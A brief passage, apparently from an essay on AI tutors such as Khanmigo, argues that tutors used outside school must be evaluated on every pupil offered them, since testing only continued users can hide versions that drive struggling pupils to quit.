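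That arrangement ends with the school day. A pupil doing homework can leave Guided Learning or study mode with a click, and no teacher will notice if she never opens Khanmigo. To reach these pupils, a developer has to make the tutor worth opening, then measure its effect by testing everyone who was offered it, including those who didn't use it. If the developer tests only pupils who kept using it, a version that causes struggling pupils to quit could look like an improvement.
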